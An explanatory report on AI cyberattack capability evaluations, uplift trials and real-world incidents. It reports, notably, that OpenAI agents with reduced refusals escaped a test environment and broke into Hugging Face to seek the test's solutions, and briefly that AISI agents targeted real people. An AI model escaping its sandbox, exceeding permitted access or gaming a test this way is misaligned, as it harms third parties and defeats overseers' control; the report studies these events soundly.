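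The Last Ones simulates the network of a small, weakly defended company, with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, longer than for any of AISI's short hacking tasks. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a factory or power station, and the attack takes seven steps. AISI planted a route to the goal in both networks, so it knew an attack was possible.

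In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two completions in ten attempts, and AISI later reported three.

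AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI pointed out that capability can rise noticeably without the release of a new model, although ten attempts are too few to measure the rise precisely.

A gain of about two percentage points in reliability at each step could explain a change of this size. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish three attempts in ten, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish six in ten.

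Some steps are much harder than others. Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet the newer checkpoint completed it only half as often. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a model that reaches step 16 of 32 may have done much less than half the work.

Where a model fails also affects how to interpret the result. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

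### What a bigger token budget buys

Each attempt in these tests had a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million increased the average number of steps completed by up to 59%, enough to take a model from 10 steps to about 16.

The extra tokens are cheap. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight models. If a model cost $85 per attempt and succeeded three times in ten, its operator would spend about $280 for each completed attack, which would take a human expert 20 hours.

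More tokens help most when a model is still making progress. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model in AISI's comparison and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. Given more tokens, a stalled model may find a way forward, or it may repeat the same mistakes.

AISI expects results to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so a model that fails at that limit might succeed for an attacker willing to pay more. The size of the budget effect is less certain for some models because AISI made fewer of the expensive attempts. For example, it made 15 attempts with Opus 4.5 at up to 10 million tokens, but only five at up to 100 million.

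### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' notice before the weights were due out.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four publicly available closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had already completed it. The two most reliable models had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

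The testers also used ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws, to measure how well Kimi K3 could write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). The overall score for the US models in this table comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the other figures come from the assessment.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
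|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Overall ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the highest level, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |

(CAISI's separate report on GLM-5.2, also from July, gave that model 21.4% on ExploitBench, so differences of a few points mean little.)

Kimi K3 could take over the whole network in The Last Ones without reaching the highest level in ExploitBench because the two tests demand different things. ExploitBench requires an attack on a modern browser with its normal defences on. The builders of The Last Ones put weaknesses in the network, and much of the difficulty lies in finding them and linking them together. A poorly protected company could therefore be at risk from a model that cannot fully exploit a single browser flaw.

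UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. A single success is enough to show this, but it is weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed. In the nine failed attempts, the model completed only about 15 steps on average.

The gap between Kimi K3 and the US models may also be smaller for a real attacker than it was in the test. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which customers would normally face. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The testers called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model meant they could run only some of their usual cyber tests.

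### Open-weight models on harder networks

Also in July, AISI released its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models, before it could test Kimi K3 on the same basis. It estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The upper end of the newer estimate came from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest hacking models even when new. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

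AISI cautioned that the July estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December, an open-weight model had reached that level. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tests both models on three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June, so the delay was four months to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release and five to the publication of its weights.

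Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports results on Doing Life, a simulated network with basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, Doing Life Advanced.

These numbers are low, but the networks were better protected than The Last Ones, and nobody can withdraw the model because its weights are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. If that figure leaves out the failed attempts, and they cost as much as the successful ones, an attacker would spend about $140 for each success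 on Doing Life, which a criminal group could still easily afford.

Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges.

### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the Zero Energy range as a company network whose designers had considered how attackers might approach it, and whose security design had been reviewed. The institute did not plant a route through the network because it wanted to find out whether a model could discover its own.

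The network took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that NCSC reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended defensive practices but still had weaknesses, as most networks do. Nobody had planted them for the models to find.

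AISI tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), so leaving that attempt out of the count is reasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three models, served as a comparison and failed every time, which suggests that the network was not simply easy to break into.

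News reports emphasised GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its typical attempt took nearly three times as long. Comparing the two successful models is more informative. The newer model's typical attempt took little more than a third as long as the older one's and cost 40% as much.

For the first time on its ranges, AISI saw the models form hypotheses about the network, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools. This makes it unlikely that they succeeded only by repeating familiar attacks with existing software. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

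### Safeguards off, nobody watching, and a head start

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the result does not show what a customer could do with the public version. It applies more directly to anyone who has a version without the safeguards or bypasses them.

Open-weight models could also make the safeguards less relevant over time. If these models continue to trail by four to seven months, one that can complete Zero Energy might appear in the first half of 2027, counting from OpenAI's publication of GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026. This is a rough estimate that would change if one developer delayed its plans by a few months.

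Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network also had no security team watching it. A real team might notice the intruder, disconnect the machines it had reached and change the passwords it had stolen. The models only had to get past protections that were already in place, and could study them for as long as they needed.

The time an attack takes would matter a great deal against such a team. If defenders had a hypothetical 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour, GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4-hour attack would go unnoticed 45% of the time and GPT-6 Astra's 42.6-hour attack only 11% of the time, though the two models did equally well in the test. Speed would help less if the defenders' alarms responded to suspicious actions, because a faster attack may involve just as many.

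The setup error is harder to assess. It gave the models a starting position inside the network that AISI had not intended, which may have let them skip some of the work the designers meant to require. Their perfect record therefore does not show that they would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

However, the head start probably does not explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so if it had the same advantage, the Astra models must have done something difficult after the head start. Real companies also make setup errors, and attackers look for them, but a model that finds such an error shows more skill than one that benefits from it by accident.

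### Which doubts Zero Energy answers

The strongest models can now get through a network that has no planted route. Both Astra models did so repeatedly. In the April tests, AISI had built a route for Mythos Preview, so that model might have succeeded only because the route was there.

The results on Zero Energy also remove much of the doubt about whether a model can sustain a long attack. The Astra models typically worked on this network for many hours without human help and completed the attack. They were also strikingly consistent, succeeding in all 12 attempts, although that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

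All 23 successes came on the same network, Zero Energy. If they all depended on one mistake in its design, the models might do much worse on a network without that mistake. Success on several independently built networks would be stronger evidence than more attempts on Zero Energy. Results from other developers' strongest models would also help, and AISI expects to test some of them.

In April, AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. For the Astra models, the answer is partly yes, because Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the earlier ranges. Many real companies have weaker controls. Their networks have grown over years and contain old equipment, and no national security agency has reviewed them. Such a company might be easier to break into than Zero Energy if nobody monitors its network, but harder if a competent team does.

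The test provides little evidence about how a model would get into a network from outside, because of the unintended starting position. It also doesn't show whether a model can avoid detection, which Ghanem had wanted to check first. AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders, where a model that sets off an alarm could lose the access it has gained.

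## Does AI help less skilled people carry out attacks?

In a trial with 157 people, 2025 AI chatbots gave beginners little measurable help in completing a whole attack. A few months later, researchers gave the same challenges to newer AI agents, which solved all of them with hardly any human help. Beginners with current tools can therefore probably do much more than those in the trial, but no public trial appears to have measured how much more.

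### How RAND ran the trial

AISI's simulated networks measure what a model can do alone. To find out what less skilled people can do with AI, AISI commissioned a randomised controlled trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Only half of the participants could use AI. RAND also grouped them by skill, separating novices from technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

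The participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of connected tasks that made up a complete simulated attack. The tasks involved working through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so a model could explain a step or write code, but the person still had to direct the attack.

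### What the trial found

AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole chain. On the two harder chains, almost nobody finished with or without it. The estimates for the easiest chain, and for speed, favoured the novices:

| Estimated benefit of AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
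| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

Suppose 12 of 40 novices finished a task without AI and 19 of 40 finished it with AI, a gap of about 18 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. An increase of that size would matter if it were real, but a trial this small can't measure it precisely.

The differences in speed were not significant either, and they are harder to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group look slower and hide part of the benefit.

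As with the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, AI could have helped people get much further through the harder chains without changing how many completed them.

### Help in getting started

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation that kept them going. "Execution" uplift would improve results on all the tasks, including the late ones.

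To see why the difference matters, suppose an attack has four stages. A novice has a 40% chance of passing the first and an 80% chance of passing each of the others, and so completes the attack about 20% of the time. If AI raises the chance at the first stage to 70% and changes nothing else, the completion rate rises to 36%. But if the novice has only a 20% chance at each later stage, the same help raises the completion rate from 0.3% to 0.6%, which no trial of this size would detect.

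This fits RAND's results, which showed a visible gain on the easiest chain and almost no completions on the harder ones. With so few completions, the trial provides little evidence about whether AI helps with the final stages.

It also matters how much of the early benefit came from motivating volunteers. A stuck volunteer has little reason to continue, whereas a criminal who expects to make money may persist without encouragement, but basic instruction would help both. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, and AI developers to avoid enabling people who could not otherwise attempt an attack. They also want future studies to focus on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

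Refusals made participants with AI less efficient. Half of these participants had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half, or about one in five AI users, needed three or more follow-ups.

### Do beginners gain more than experts?

RAND's estimates suggest that AI narrows the gap between novices and more technical people, an effect that researchers call skill-levelling. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a three-day hacking contest run by the company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams with AI were much more productive than those without it, but less skilled teams with AI did worse.

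The contest was much larger than RAND's trial, but teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. Beginners who entered with an agent may have differed from those who entered without one, so the contest can't show that AI held beginners back.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "less skilled" means, because a beginner at hacking can be very good at using AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people, mostly undergraduates, in a 24-hour university contest. Among those who reported little knowledge of hacking puzzles but a lot of experience with AI, 64% scored intermediate to high. Among those with little experience of either, 85% solved at most one puzzle.

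The groups were small and people rated their own skills, but the chat logs show how the difference could arise. Experienced AI users gave the model more technical detail and succeeded at 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for inexperienced users. The weakest teams often pasted in the whole puzzle again and again, hoping for a better answer, which Tang and colleagues compare to playing a slot machine. This approach worked only 13% of the time.

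A few beginners did much better by using the assistant as a teacher. One asked it question after question, solved several puzzles, and finished second among the participants who had reported no experience in any area of the contest. This person later said the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

### RAND's challenges without the participants

The models in RAND's trial were out of date by the time RAND published it in May 2026. In a follow-up the next month, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when programs stopped responding.

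The improvement over the trial is very large, but the models were newer and now worked as agents that could run commands, see the results and try again. The older models might also have done much better as agents than as chatbots, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from using newer models.

The low cost may also be a slight underestimate. In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target. An attacker might also find a system in that state if its owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in, but attacking such a system is easier than starting from nothing.

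Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. This is reasonable, because the agent needed little from its operator. But the operators were researchers who knew that every challenge had a solution. A novice might stop too early or fail to notice that the agent was stuck.

Repeating the trial with the same challenges would probably show a very large benefit from AI, because novices could hand the whole job to the agent while people without AI would still fail the harder chains. But that would add little to what the follow-up already found. A trial can reveal more about the person's contribution if it uses challenges that the agent sometimes fails on its own.

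*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems, based on interviews with 16 people who had run trials of this kind in several fields. Models change quickly, what people can do without the tested AI also shifts, and participants differ widely in how well they use AI. Researchers therefore can't adjust a result from August 2025 models for 2026 simply by adding the improvement in the models' own scores.

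### A person with AI and an AI alone

RAND's trial measured uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do, whereas its follow-up study measured how well the AI does with almost no human assistance. Reports often use the word "help" for both. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), for example, defines help as autonomous performance, not uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report separate scores for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI.

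Tang and colleagues found that people with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, even though they could simply let it work. They ran four AI agents on the contest's 17 new puzzles, using the same three Claude models that were available to the human participants. The best combination of agent and model scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95.

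Most of the human teams did worse, even though they had access to the same models. Tang and colleagues think the main obstacle was often how people used the AI, because they wrote poor prompts and left out information it needed. People also rarely questioned its suggestions, rejecting fewer than 1% of the commands it proposed.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They had up to three attempts at each puzzle, and only the best of 12 combinations took second place. With the weakest model, no agent scored more than 1,100 points. The agents could also use tools more freely than a person could through the chat assistant.

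A skilled person can still improve on an agent's result. The developers of the best agent gave it occasional guidance on the five puzzles it had failed, and it solved two of them. That raised its score to 5,700, which would have won the contest. On one puzzle, the agent had wasted its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen. A person then told it to examine the code instead, which a novice might not have known to suggest.

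### A newer trial with AI agents

The newest controlled study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gave people an agent instead of a chatbot. The researchers recruited 40 people for an exercise in penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired people with similar experience, then randomly chose one person in each pair to use Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other person could not use any language model.

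Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network. Experts awarded between one and eight points for each weakness a participant demonstrated, depending on how serious it was. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself:

| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in an internal system | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

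The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims about AI. The difference in scores meets that standard (P < 0.001).

The agent alone scored higher than the average person who used it, but all its findings were in the outer part of the network. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together got further than either could easily get alone. The agent had only one run, which weakens the evidence that the people were necessary. If it had the same 65% chance of getting inside as the people who used it, it would have had a 35% chance of failing in that run.

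These results look much better for AI than RAND's, but the studies differ in several ways besides the newer model and the use of an agent. Yu and colleagues gave credit for each weakness, whereas RAND's main result required people to complete a whole attack. Yu and colleagues also chose a model that seldom refused authorised security work, while refusals slowed down many of RAND's participants.

Yu and colleagues did not set out to recruit novices, which is the most important difference when considering less skilled attackers. All 40 participants, with or without AI, gained a foothold in the outer network, and the highest scorer, with 158, worked without AI. People this skilled may be better than beginners at directing an agent, or they may need one less.

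The participants with AI also had more trouble staying within the part of the network they had permission to attack. Fifteen of the 20 went outside it at least once, compared with two of the 20 without AI. The group with AI made 505 such attempts and the group without made eight, though four people made most of the 505. A criminal would not care about permission, but such stray activity could alert a company that was watching its network.

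## What does evidence from real systems add?

AI models can find serious, unplanted flaws in real software, and in July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. But records of real attacks don't show how much harm AI has added, because many attacks go unnoticed and nobody knows what attackers would have done without AI. There is much less public evidence for biology.

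### The UK government's code pilot

The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a 2026 pilot in which nine government organisations used AI to search their own public code for weaknesses. Over a month of weekly sessions, they recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let an outsider run code on government systems.

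Not every finding is a new or usable weakness. The teams already knew about some of the 407 and had other protections against them. For the rest, someone had to confirm the problem, decide how urgent it was, and then write and test a repair. AI made the search much faster, but repairs still had to go through the organisations' ordinary procedures.

According to the centre, the organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The centre does not say how many they fixed in total. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* goes further than this official account, reporting that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities".

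The centre said it was essential to triage findings, sorting them by whether they are real and how much they matter. AI agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. One team had six agents work in sequence, each challenging the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding because a backup mechanism was in place. A person still checked every line before the team passed anything on.

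If an engineer needed two hours to check each finding, checking all 407 would take about 22 working weeks and cost far more than the £13,000 in tokens. The £32 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a similar exercise would cost.

The pilot also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the weaknesses people would have found without AI. One team gave its model the results of conventional scanning tools to start from, so that team's findings can't be attributed to AI alone. However, the teams found critical weaknesses in code that had passed extensive checks before publication.

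### When findings outrun repairs

Anthropic met the same problem on a much larger scale. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic said progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

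That limit was severe for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of the vulnerabilities (6%), according to the company's count, quoted in Openwall (2026). Among the most serious vulnerabilities, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 (14%), according to an article on longform.social, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs.

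The project was less than two months old, so low numbers were to be expected. But outsiders have also had trouble checking Anthropic's figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) objected that the company was withholding details and asking the public to trust it. The security company VulnCheck later found that Anthropic's summary page listed 421 findings as patched, while its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed.

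An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it until a maintainer releases a patch and users install it. The NCSC has therefore advised organisations to think about what they want to achieve before they start searching for flaws with AI. They will still need patching, human expertise and an accurate record of the systems they own, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

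### AISI's test on its own cloud platform

Finding weaknesses in code is only part of an attack. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute used several models to attack a copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same defences and monitoring as the real platform but held no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see.

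AISI tried three methods. A coding agent reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher worked with a model, approving each of its actions. The autonomous agent and the researcher both found a serious weakness that routine review would probably have missed. One model found it with less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI has since fixed the weakness.

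The code review was the easiest method to start and seemed to need the least human work. It also produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them or impossible to exploit in practice, and some were deliberate design choices. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort through the reports, so the code review ended up needing more human work than any other method.

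The exercise also provided some evidence about detection, which AISI's simulated networks had not tested. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, so a company with only basic alerts might miss such an intruder. A more advanced system correctly flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, but AISI did not report whether a security team acting on those alerts could have stopped the agent in time.

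The test covered one platform, and its owners started the models inside it, whereas an outside attacker would first have to get in. But the weaknesses were real and AISI had not known about them, so the models could not have succeeded by following a route that a test designer had prepared.

### Irregular's tests on current products

Irregular tests models on a wider range of real targets in a set of challenges called FrontierCyber. Each challenge gives the model a security goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware. Irregular plants no flaw and prepares no route, so the model may have to find a weakness that nobody knew about. Working with OpenAI, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol:

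| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

In total, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The improvement on the easiest tier is striking, but the totals are probably a better measure of progress than any single tier. The tiers reflect how hard Irregular expected the challenges to be, and those predictions were imperfect, since both models did better on the "hard" tier than on the "medium" one.

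Success in a test can fall short of operational capability, even when the target is a real product. Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices, which Irregular is reporting to the companies and projects responsible. One was in a common browser, but a layer of the browser's protection had been switched off for the test. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second flaw to get past that layer.

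The unsolved challenges are harder to interpret because, when nobody has planted a flaw, the product may have no weakness for the model to exploit. Irregular reports that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. On Irregular's separate short tasks in evasion, Astra also scored about the same as Sol (52% against 51%), although it was much better at breaking in.

### How much did Mythos Preview change in practice?

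When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each claim.

There was clear evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend in exploitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 sets of tests into one index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

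Epoch AI had no suitable, unsaturated test of how well models find vulnerabilities, so it looked at real software and counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 major organisations. In April 2026, when Project Glasswing began, the count was about 2.4 times its 2025 level, and in May it was 3.6 times that level.

Spending rose at the same time, so this is weaker evidence for a better model than it looks. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free model use to the project. If a company spends ten times as much on searching and finds four times as many flaws, its new model may be no better at finding them than its old one.

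The software library curl was a harder test, because its maintainers had already used several AI tools to check the code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding problems than earlier tools. The UK pilot also found that many leading and slightly weaker models are about equally good at scanning code when people use them well.

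Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. The model can often write a working exploit, which proves that a flaw is real. Curl's maintainers thought the number of false alarms was low, although four out of five reports on curl were false alarms. Given how much expert time the UK pilot and AISI spent on checking, even a modest reduction in false alarms could be valuable.

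### What companies' misuse records contain

Defenders' trials show what AI can do on real systems, but not how attackers use it. Most public evidence of attackers' use comes from AI companies, which can see how people use their models.

In an early example, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries, for Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They used these attempts to design 50 new challenges. The Gemini model they tested solved 12 of the 50, but none of the 12 hardest. They concluded in March 2025 that AI was giving attackers greater speed and scale but not enabling disruptive change.

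That conclusion is now mainly of historical interest. The 12,000 cases were also attempts to use AI, so the total does not measure how many attacks succeeded or how much AI helped.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a much more automated operation. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies and government agencies, and breached a small number. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

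The share of work done by AI does not measure uplift. A state with plenty of skilled staff might have breached the same organisations without AI, but more slowly or at greater expense. The model also invented login details and presented public information as secret, and Anthropic considered such mistakes an obstacle to full autonomy.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One espionage group, which Anthropic linked to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

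Anthropic concluded from such cases that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. The cases partly support this, because individuals and small groups ran campaigns that Anthropic thinks would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. They show that some attackers can now do much more with AI, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

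### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It did not yet know whose model was responsible.

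Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased prototype could hack, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI also found that they had used accounts on four other services, and Fortune (2026) reported that the technology company Modal Labs was among those affected.

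Investigators later found that the attack was larger than first known. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's later findings that the agents had reached five customers' datasets, an internal database, credentials and some of the company's source code. Dubach says the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, with two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. This differs from METR's six days, perhaps because the investigators counted different activity.

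In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported AI carrying out a complete attack by itself in the real world. The intrusion made that statement out of date within five months. The target was a working company with its own security staff, and no tester had set up a way in. OpenAI said the incident implied that capabilities seen in AISI's tests "do apply in real-world settings".

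A single intrusion cannot show how often such an attack would succeed, though. Hugging Face did detect the agents and stop them, with the help of AI tools of its own, but only after they had reached internal data. The agents also had advantages that most criminals lack, including an unreleased model and OpenAI's computing resources. (AISI had to contain an incident of its own the same month, when AISI agents under test directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations.)

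GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, yet it took part in a successful intrusion at Hugging Face. The stronger prototype or the large number of agents may explain the success, or Hugging Face may have been easier to break into. A model's failure on one difficult simulated network is not good evidence that real companies are safe from it.

### What incident records leave out

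Misuse records include only misuse that someone noticed. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it cannot see what people do with a competitor's model, or with an open-weight model on their own computers. Attackers who are good at hiding are also less likely to appear in the data.

A lack of reported misuse is hard to interpret. In the cases it reported in September 2026, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, apart from one case of illicit copying. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards, and it may well be right, but the same result could occur if attackers had less access to those models or hid their activity better.

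Better detection can also make attacks appear to increase when they have not. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and defenders detect 30% in the first year and 40% in the second. The recorded number rises from 300 to 400. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason the effect of AI on the number of attacks remains uncertain.

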